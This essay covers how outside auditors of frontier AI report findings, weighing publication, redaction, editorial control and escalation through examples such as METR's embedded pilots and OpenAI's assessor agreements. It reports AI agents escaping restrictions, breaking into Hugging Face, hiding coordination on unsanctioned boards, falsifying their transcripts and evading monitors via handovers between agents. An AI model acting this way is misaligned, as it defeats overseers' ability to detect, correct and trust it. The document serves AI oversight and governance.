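# How Third-Party Auditors Should Report Frontier AI Safety Findings to Developers and Regulators

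## How a safety finding travels from auditor to developer, regulator and public

In third-party auditing of frontier AI, outside organisations examine the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier" for general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in existence. In the paper's account, an auditor verifies a developer's safety and security claims and measures the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require access to non-public information.

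An audit finding is a statement about a model, a safeguard or a practice, which the auditor may pass on with or without the supporting evidence. A reporting channel is the agreed arrangement for who receives findings, when and in what detail, and who may change them on the way. In 2026, developers and auditors had no common standard for these channels, and most of the terms were set in private contracts.

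### Who takes part

Auditors, whom many writers call evaluators or assessors, form a small field. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* puts it at a few dozen organisations worldwide, citing Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, are nonprofits. The consulting firm Accenture has entered the field through its AI business, Faculty. Government agencies and academics can also evaluate models. Within the developer, the team that built a safeguard, the senior employee responsible for safety and the board of directors may each learn of a finding at a different time, or not at all. Outside the developer, a finding may reach regulators and the public, which here includes investors, insurers, customers and rival developers.

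In most audits so far, auditors have tested a model from outside the company, through a software interface, before its release. In an embedded assessment, auditors work inside the company, with access to internal systems, staff and documents much like that of employees. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, the first took place in March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

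Auditors also differ in where their facts come from. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, distinguishes producing new facts, such as by testing whether a model has a dangerous capability, from analysing evidence, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage. Shlegeris thinks the two call for different skills and doubts that one organisation should do both, although METR did both in its *Frontier Risk Report* on four developers.

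The distinction between producing facts and reviewing evidence matters for reporting because it determines whose secrets need protecting. Shlegeris classified thirteen kinds of audit, some real and some only proposed. The only auditors who withheld facts of their own (presumably things like test questions, which stop being useful once public) were among those who produced facts. Auditors who reviewed evidence had only the developer's information to keep confidential.

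### One finding, from test to response

Suppose an auditor spends three weeks at a developer testing a monitor, which is software that reads what the company's AI agents do on its computers and raises an alarm when an action looks harmful. The auditor stages 200 harmful acts, and the monitor misses 36 (18%). In 30 of those 36 cases, the agent had handed the harmful step to a second agent, whose activity never reached the monitor. These numbers are invented, but a similar weakness appeared in METR's pilot at Anthropic, where changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and removed it from monitoring entirely.

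The developer's first chance to stop this finding is to leave the monitor out of the agreed scope, or to give access too late for anyone to count the monitor's misses. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model. Under AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several auditors have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and, NPR reports, ended up with four days.

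Once the auditor has a finding, it tells the developer privately. A finding can lead to a fix without being made public. For example, after METR identified a bug that had left subagents' calls unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But if nobody above the team that built the monitor receives the finding, that team can ignore it and not pass it on.

The developer then reads the draft for errors. In the invented case, its engineers show that 6 of the misses occurred during an outage of the test system. The auditor removes those 6 tests and reports 30 misses in 194, about 15%. This correction also makes the finding clearer, because every remaining miss involves the second agent. The engineers may also ask to change "missed" to "did not flag in real time", because a weekly review of the logs would have caught some of the acts. It takes judgement to decide whether that change corrects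 an error or only softens the finding, and the agreement should say who decides. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct facts without undue influence on the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues describe a check with a time limit, which prevents endless delay. The auditor may also soften a finding without being asked. METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies, because it works with nonpublic models and uses AI products without paying the full cost of computing.

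The next step is redaction, the removal of material before the report reaches some of its readers. The developer has a good reason to remove the route through the second agent, at least until it has closed that route. It may also call the 15% figure commercially sensitive. With both removed, those readers learn only that the monitor missed some staged acts, not whether it missed 1% or 50% of them.

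Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting a developer redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI's November 2026 terms with the auditor Apollo Research, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, contain a similar prohibition. The categories Amodei would let developers redact are wide, though. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Earlier limits were looser. When METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the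 scope and terms. Some context was removed from METR's *Frontier Risk Report* without a mark at each gap. Charnock and colleagues would have the auditor say whether a redaction is material to the conclusions, which in the invented case would at least warn readers that the missing number was important.

Editorial control, the right to settle a report's final wording, is the decisive power at publication. If the auditor holds it, the developer can object but cannot veto. An agreement may also contain an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings altogether, as long as the public learns the audit's purpose and dates. Reuters saw a contract with terms that can bar an auditor from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over embedded auditors'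 publications, and one person said that Anthropic's talks with some auditors appeared to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that auditors it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves a right to approve new auditors' reports. OpenAI said that it does not seek approval over the full text.

The last step is the developer's response. Because the finding is non-binding, meaning that no law or contract obliges anyone to act on it, the developer may repair the monitor, promise a repair, contest the result or do nothing. A duty to commission an audit, such as the one Illinois' SB 315 places on large developers, is not a duty to act on what the auditor finds. If the developer refuses to repair the monitor, somebody needs the power to order the repair, and METR's public report on its pilot describes no procedure for a refusal by Anthropic.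 An auditor who is no longer on site may not learn whether the developer acted until the next audit.

### How much to disclose, and how far to escalate

Charnock and colleagues arrange the choices on two scales. On one, they distinguish four levels of public disclosure, and they assume that at every level the developer has already received the full findings in private.

| Public disclosure | What an outsider learns in the invented case | Main drawback |
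|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that an audit took place | The developer faces no public pressure to repair the monitor |
| A statement that a review occurred | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | Readers may mistake participation for good practice |
| A summary report | That the monitor missed staged acts, what access the auditor had, and what it recommends | Readers cannot examine the evidence |
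| A detailed report | The method, the 194 tests, the 30 misses and the open questions, less any redactions | More work, more argument over redactions, and more risk of exposing the weakness |

They recommend detailed reports at least once a quarter, with the auditor keeping editorial control. But they put more weight on clear commitments about what the auditor will disclose, and on guarantees that the developer cannot block it, than on the length of the reports. That seems right, because a detailed report under an exit clause may shrink to a bare statement that a review occurred whenever the findings are bad, whereas a short summary without such a clause will not.

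The other scale concerns escalation, the passing of a serious or unresolved finding to a higher authority. At the lowest level, the auditor has no formal way to take a finding further if the monitor team doesn't act on it. At the next level, the auditor must share the findings with a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is formally accountable for the developer's response. That person may still have reasons to play down a finding, or may lack the influence to get leadership to approve a fix that means switching off useful agents for a month. Escalating to an independent oversight body, such as the board, brings in people who can order the developer to act. This works only if they are actually independent and the agreement defines which findings are serious enough to reach them.

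At the highest level, the auditor would write a tailored, largely unredacted report for a government body, which might have powers to investigate or to require a remedy. This arrangement may lead developers to decline to host auditors at all, so Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the senior employee and the board, and turning to government later if the other routes fail. They would also protect individual auditors who report serious risks or wrongdoing to the authorities on their own initiative.

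Public disclosure and formal escalation don't always go together. METR published its findings from Anthropic, apparently without any formal escalation procedure. A regulator could also receive every finding while the public receives none. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and summaries or redacted versions to everyone else.

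### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. METR and Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips for evading restrictions and detection. OpenAI kept quiet about that episode until researchers found out, which perhaps makes it the more instructive of the two for anyone designing a reporting channel.

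On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to permanently hosting independent evaluators with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. In Nolan's account, the evaluators would also have the right to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea the same day and added that "we will do the same" (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development*, 2026). The promises left much about reporting undecided, and when Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator later that month, it said it was still working out how Faculty would report its findings.

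A voluntary White House accord followed on 29 September, signed by President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists four layers of oversight: technical and operational controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and is responsible for seeing that the company fixes the problems they find. Reporting to the committee corresponds to the oversight-body level on the scale of escalation, though the companies have only promised to do it. The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

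### Four positions

Proposals for a reporting channel come down to four positions, which their supporters sometimes combine:

- The auditor should publish its findings together with the evidence, and the developer should have no power over the text beyond a narrow right of redaction.
- The auditor should publish its conclusions and keep the evidence confidential, so that developers can show it more than they would show the public.
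- The auditor should report to a government body, which can receive secrets that the public cannot and may have the power to act on them.
- An intermediary should receive the report and pass on a filtered or blurred message by a rule fixed in advance, an idea from economic theory that aims to weaken the motive for shading the report in the first place.

The disagreement is partly about how much developers would hide from auditors, or refuse to show them, if they expected it to be published. It is also about whether readers can judge a conclusion without its evidence, and what they will infer from gaps in the text. Supporters of government reporting have to assume that the agency has the staff and powers to use what it receives. The case for filtering findings before passing them on depends on showing that the people supplying the information would become candid enough to make up for what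 the filter removes. All four positions also depend on whether auditors who rely on developers for money or access report accurately, and whether anyone acts on non-binding findings.

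## The case for publishing findings and evidence under the auditor's control

Nobody has to act on an auditor's findings, so supporters of full publication want outsiders to be able to judge those findings for themselves. Readers who have the evidence can tell a well-supported finding from a tentative one and notice what the auditor never tested. Other developers can check their own systems for the same weakness. Charnock and colleagues give both of these reasons, and add that readers need the detail to judge whether a promised fix would solve the problem. Publication also lets outsiders catch the auditor's mistakes. Otherwise only the developer can spot them, and it has little reason to point out the ones in its favour.

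### Terms for publication

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, six days after Amodei promised to host auditors permanently. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it, as did staff of METR and SecureBio, all in a personal capacity. Two people who co-wrote the GovAI paper also signed, so the letter and the paper are not entirely separate endorsements.

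The signatories want developers to allow the release of findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process. A developer could remove material only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. This list is narrower than Amodei's, which also covers legally privileged and commercially sensitive material. The difference would matter for a number like the 15% miss rate in the invented monitor test. A developer could plausibly call that number commercially sensitive, since customers might leave over it, but would struggle to call it critical intellectual property.

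Most of the letter's other conditions protect the auditor's freedom to publish. The developer should not own or govern the auditor, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. The developer should not sue the auditor over an unflattering conclusion, and the auditor's funding should be secure enough to survive such a conclusion. The auditor should be able to speak to the board promptly, without anyone filtering what it says.

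The signatories want each developer to host several audit organisations and let them report disagreements with each other or with the company's staff. This makes publishing the evidence more important, because if two auditors reach opposite verdicts on the same monitor and publish only the verdicts, readers have no basis for choosing between them.

Charnock and colleagues propose applying similar principles in quarterly reports. Each report would cover the scope of the work, the findings and supporting evidence, the main uncertainties, any redactions that affect the conclusions, and recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would have only a narrow right to redact. It would publish its own response, stating which recommendations it will adopt and when, and why it is declining the others, and would later publish updates on its progress.

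California's SB 53 also sets three months as the default interval for developers to send the state a summary of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. Charnock and colleagues favour frequent reports because internal models and safeguards change so quickly that findings go out of date. The burden would fall mainly on auditors, though, and few organisations can do the work.

### Testing a stated claim

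Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September, sets out a framework for claim-based assessments with public reports. In these assessments, the developer makes a specific safety claim, and the auditor tries to verify or falsify it, then publishes the verdict and its limits. The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, accepts that outside assessors may be able to validate critical safety claims. The disagreement is therefore more about who should see the results than about whether auditors should test claims.

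Take the developer in the invented case, and suppose it claims that its monitor reads everything its AI agents do on company computers and flags at least 80% of harmful acts. The auditor would start with the developer's own test results, which may rest on weak attacks or leave out part of the system. It would ask the engineers where they suspect gaps, and then attack the monitor directly. The claim has two parts, and they need different tests:

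| Part of the claim | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads everything agents do | Search for activity that never reaches it | A second agent's activity never reaches it | False |
| It flags at least 80% of harmful acts | Stage harmful acts and count the alarms | It flags 164 of 194, about 85% | True for this set of tests |

One counterexample falsifies the claim about coverage. The claim about the detection rate is still true, but only because of the tests the auditor happened to choose. If the 30 missed acts were the only ones in which one agent handed the harmful step to another, the monitor caught all 164 acts by a single agent and none of the handovers. The same monitor would then have caught 50% of the acts if the auditor had staged handovers in half of the 194 tests.

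A reader who learns only that the auditor verified the 80% claim would be badly misled. With the breakdown, the reader can work out that if a share *h* of real harmful acts involves a handover, the monitor will catch about 1 − *h* of them. The published limits should therefore include that nobody knows *h*, that zero misses in 164 tests of acts by a single agent is still consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 2% for such acts (roughly 3 divided by 164, at 95% confidence), and that a real agent may try things the auditor did not think of.

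Supporters of publication do not ask auditors to publish all of this, which would also tell an attacker how to get past the monitor. The letter allows redaction for security and public safety, and Apollo Research's norm is to share sensitive information with as few people as practical. The auditor can also withhold the details of a bypass until the developer has fixed it, which may take less than a day, as it did with one bug METR found at Anthropic. The argument for waiting is weaker for flaws in a monitor's design that may take months to repair. Even then, the auditor could publish the number of tests in one class and the fact that the monitor missed every act in them, without describing the class.

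Showing that a developer's claim is false can also create legal trouble for the developer, especially if it made the claim in public. Charnock and colleagues discuss almost exactly this situation, in which a company assures the public that its monitor works and the monitor then fails to detect unauthorised activity. Courts can also demand an auditor's records. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a breach of its systems. As long as audits are voluntary, developers that host auditors take on legal risks that others avoid, and may respond by giving auditors less access.

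Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept these risks, because an audit can reassure outsiders only if it can uncover something embarrassing. The agreement can reduce the risk by requiring the auditor to tell the developer, where the law allows, about any demand for records and to seek a protective order. The Capital One case also counts against secrecy as a remedy, since a court can order a company to hand over an unpublished report. Still, a public report makes it much easier for potential plaintiffs to learn that there is something to ask for.

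A developer that chooses which claims to make in its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, can also choose easy ones. Apollo addresses this for scheming (a model pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate) by listing four claims that it thinks every safety case must make. With a fixed list, readers can see when a claim is missing.

Some of the most important claims depend on the evidence that developers are least willing to publish. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming. It wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions of the model, the environments and reward signals used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A developer would probably treat much of this as a trade secret. The claim-based method would still produce a verdict, but legitimate redactions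 might remove most of the evidence. Full publication looks easier for claims about monitors and permissions than for claims about training.

### The investigation at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident gave outsiders a chance to publish detailed findings about a serious failure. OpenAI's agents had found a way to exchange messages during a test that was supposed to isolate them, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August, ten days after the last visit. METR says that it took no payment from OpenAI, although it used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

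The report answers seven agreed questions, including what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned about it, and whether they tried to conceal it. It includes counts, graphs, excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and a long account of the method and its weaknesses. It also lists what the investigators did not examine. They had no mandate to ask how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered. Its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that period ended. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

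The investigators listed the limits they worked under, including the lack of direct access to infrastructure data and to the main model. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. Many of the records were missing small parts. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on.

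Because of this last limit, readers should give less weight to one of the more reassuring findings, that the agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. GPT-5.6 Sol did the search behind that finding. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis. A short summary could easily have included the finding and left out the reason to doubt it. I think this is the best argument in the report for publishing evidence.

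METR also got better evidence by stating the gaps in its drafts. After the first visit, it had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and it wrote in its draft that it could not draw confident conclusions from them. After the second visit, it warned that the set covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI checked, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited the investigators back to work with about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search. To test the larger set, METR took 100 random messages from the agents' message board. It traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and believes it found the source of another six.

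The investigators learned only from the fuller records that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. An auditor who can publish a caveat gives the developer a reason to fix the problem it describes, although OpenAI may have supplied the extra data without considering how the caveat would look in print.

OpenAI's right of redaction was far broader than the letter's signatories would allow. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 on intellectual property grounds, and METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. Readers have to trust METR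 on this. If OpenAI had removed something else important, METR could have said so but could not have restored the material.

Developers also worry about the secrets that auditors will remember after an audit. Charnock and colleagues propose that auditors use company devices, leave copies on site, and wait before taking a job with a competitor. Certain senior US bank examiners already face a one-year ban on paid work for banks they have supervised. An auditor under such restrictions could in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

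The hardest objection for supporters of publication is that a developer embarrassed by one report may not invite the auditor again. METR admits in a footnote that concern about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders, along with its own need for good relations with companies, influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It also changed the emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI. METR stands by its substantive claims, but its account shows that an auditor can soften a report even if the developer removes nothing.

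The letter proposes secure funding and protection from retaliation, but neither obliges a developer to invite an auditor back. The continuous access that Charnock and colleagues recommend would help more, because an auditor that already has access under agreed terms does not need a new invitation after each incident, though it would still have to worry about whether the developer will renew those terms.

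Less than three weeks after the August report, Altman made his promise that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators. This is only mild evidence against the objection, because METR had praised OpenAI's cooperation and the incident was already public. The reported negotiations over editorial control that followed suggest that developers may keep admitting auditors while bargaining over the text of their reports.

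## The case for publishing conclusions and keeping the evidence confidential

A developer that expects its records to be published has good reason not to show them to an auditor. Supporters of confidentiality would have the auditor publish only its conclusions, in exchange for access to records that the developer would never make public. The public would get a less detailed report, but from an auditor who had seen more of the developer's records.

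The invented monitor missed every harmful act that one agent handed to another, so its real detection rate depends on how common such handovers are. The developer's logs of ordinary work might help estimate that, but they also reveal what its engineers are building. Suppose the developer lets the auditor read the logs in confidence, and the auditor finds that agents hand over 4% of their tasks. The auditor can then publish the conclusion that the monitor would probably catch more than nine in ten harmful acts, without printing anything from the logs.

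The auditor reached this conclusion by assuming, without telling readers, that harmful acts involve handovers about as often as ordinary tasks do. That assumption would be wrong for an agent that had discovered the gap, because it would use a handover for every harmful act and the monitor would catch none of them. The auditor could have published the assumption and withheld only the 4%, so a report can protect the developer's evidence and still give readers more than a verdict.

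Keeping evidence confidential in exchange for more access is worthwhile if the access improves the auditor's judgement enough to make up for readers being unable to check its work. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader starts with even odds that the monitor is adequate. An auditor restricted to publishable evidence reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, so a favourable verdict leaves the reader 70% confident. With confidential access, the auditor would be right 90% of the time, but suppose it also changes a share *s* of its unfavourable verdicts on bad monitors into favourable ones. It then passes 90% of good monitors, and passes bad ones with probability 0.1 + 0.9*s*. A favourable verdict now leaves the reader with confidence of 0.9 / (1 + 0.9*s*), which stays above 70% as long as *s* is below about a third. If confidential access raised the auditor's accuracy only to 75%, changing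 one in ten of those unfavourable verdicts would cancel the gain in the reader's confidence.

So the bargain can survive a fair amount of doubt about the auditor, but only if the developer really does open up.

### Conclusions that rest on unstated facts

Buck Shlegeris calls this method "evidence-laundering", a term he does not mean as an insult and expects to replace. By his definition, a report does this when its conclusion relies on facts it does not state, as when an auditor writes that, based on private facts, the monitor looks adequate. Reporting that the monitor missed 30 of 194 staged acts is not evidence-laundering, even though readers must trust the count.

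If a report says only that a result is "adequate", readers have to accept the auditor's standard along with the facts. If it gives the count, they can decide for themselves that 15% is too many misses for a company whose agents handle medical records, or tolerable for one whose agents draft advertisements.

Five of the thirteen kinds of audit that Shlegeris classified withhold the developer's facts in this way. Three are security penetration testing, METR's attack on Anthropic's monitors, and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. The other two are proposals that nobody had yet carried out. The method looks easiest to defend in security testing, because the evidence there is often a working attack.

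Shlegeris argues that the choice of method should depend on the audit's purpose. An auditor that mainly wants to press companies to behave better should make them easy to compare. An auditor that mainly wants to inform people about the overall level of risk, and relies on private information, should probably make comparison hard, because a company that fears coming last will share less. On this view, conclusion-only reporting is much better suited to assessing how dangerous AI agents inside the leading companies currently are than to helping a customer choose a supplier.

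A developer may withhold information even when promised confidentiality, and the auditor must then decide how to judge what it can't see. If the auditor makes its best guess, a company whose practices are worse than outsiders suppose benefits from hiding them. If it assumes the worst, the company can dismiss the result as uninformed. Shlegeris gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies and marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little. This made the ratings less credible to some people at Google DeepMind. He still thinks auditors should plausibly try assuming the worst. If they did so in a conclusion-only report, they would at least have to tell readers, who otherwise couldn't tell whether a low rating reflected missing evidence or bad practice.

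### METR's report on four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* applied a mild form of the method to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was.

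METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public text, but they received a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

METR sorted its evidence under means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards). It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. These conclusions concern the state of the industry,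 and Shlegeris's argument favours confidentiality for questions of that kind.

The companies could ask METR to anonymise facts as well as to remove them. Anonymity is hard to provide with only four companies. If METR writes that one company's monitor has a certain gap, each company has a one-in-four chance of being the one described, and any detail that rules out two of them raises that to one in two for the others. The auditor may therefore have to omit such details along with the name. METR acknowledges that its report left out a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, though it does not attribute all of these omissions to anonymity. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. Shlegeris says that little was withheld from this report, but that comparing the companies is very difficult, by design.

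In return, METR says, it got more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had in earlier engagements. Some earlier arrangements had required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval. Four competitors took part in the same exercise, which might have been hard to arrange if the report had ranked them. But nobody can say how much of this access METR owed to anonymity, because it made other concessions at the same time. The largest let any company leave without public notice any time before it approved the use of its information.

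Without attribution, the published findings were less useful to readers who needed to know about a particular company. If one of the four had left its agents almost unmonitored, an unattributed sentence about the gap would have led readers to suspect all of them, sparing the careless company some of the blame and denying a careful one credit for its work. The private reports could still prompt a company to fix a problem, but its customers and investors would not know the problem existed.

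METR also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and in some cases left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. These terms seem a reasonable compromise if the purpose was a first estimate of the danger across the industry. Holding a company to a standard would require different terms, and METR wants clearer standards for what future assessors and the public should see.

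METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms in a later pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the auditors could not independently disclose those redactions. When the same two organisations investigated the Hugging Face attack that summer, they could mark where OpenAI had made cuts. The pilot's summary had no such marks, so readers could not distinguish what the auditors had chosen to leave out from anything OpenAI had removed.

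### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. OpenAI's earlier *strengthening safety with external testing* described its outside testing mainly as work on early versions of a model before release. The new assessors would get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on the task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

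The four assessors have different jobs and different limits:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Announced or reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, specific models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a preliminary agreement to test its monitoring too | The selected run, and "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" |
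| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", with little further detail |

Apollo and METR are both limited in what they can investigate at OpenAI. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months testing four fixed claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it in internal use. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments, but only within one run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. To learn whether a worrying behavior had begun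 in an earlier run, METR would presumably have to ask OpenAI for wider access.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. The exception for intellectual property is hard to reconcile with the case for confidentiality, which is that developers should be willing to show auditors their secrets because the secrets will stay out of the report. OpenAI can both keep a secret from Apollo and ask Apollo to remove confidential material from the text, though the case for confidentiality requires only the second protection. OpenAI's best defence is that redaction can't stop auditors from remembering secrets and taking them to rivals, a worry that Reuters reports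 at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI chooses the employees to whom Apollo may speak, though Apollo can suggest candidates. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an unlisted employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An unlisted engineer therefore could not warn Apollo about the monitor without the company hearing of it. Some may be wary of this because two people whom OpenAI dismissed in October said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this.

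Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule has some merit because employees misremember things and may talk more freely if a casual remark cannot appear in a public report. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a fact, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The limits on scope make the rule more restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells the assessors that the hypothetical monitor was switched off for two weeks in May. If the agreed period begins in June, the assessors may have no logs to confirm the outage. They would need the developer to attest to it, and if the developer declined, they could report the refusal but not the outage.

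Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one covering tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Each will set out the methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, explicitly including the evidence behind a conclusion, according to Apollo's summary of the terms as quoted by thezvi. A heavily redacted report could therefore be the kind Shlegeris describes, with a verdict based on facts that readers never see. But Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, which is a clear improvement on the summer pilot.

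Goodfire's arrangement is harder to treat as a public audit. Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work goes on, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the help for OpenAI. The public report from such a project is secondary, and a developer has less to fear from it.

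The word "request" leaves open who decides if OpenAI asks Apollo to remove the hypothetical 15% miss rate and Apollo refuses. Apollo's short public statement on disclosure names no arbiter, although the contract may. Without one, Apollo's practical remedy is its right to describe how the redaction affected the report. That takes little effort and no third party, but the number is still left out. An arbiter with access to the full text could decide whether the number was really confidential without making it public.

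**Publication delay.** The same statement gives no deadline for OpenAI's review. If a developer can take as long as it likes, its right to ask for redactions can become a right to delay publication, and a report on a fast-changing monitor loses much of its value after a few months. Earlier practice varied. METR gave the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report* a week with a non-final draft, after they had already approved the use of their information. The summary of the summer pilot at OpenAI came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. A fixed review period, after which the auditor may publish with any unresolved redactions marked, would protect OpenAI's secrets without letting it control when the report comes out.

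### The dispute over employee-level access

Many researchers think the November terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes. She said only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate.

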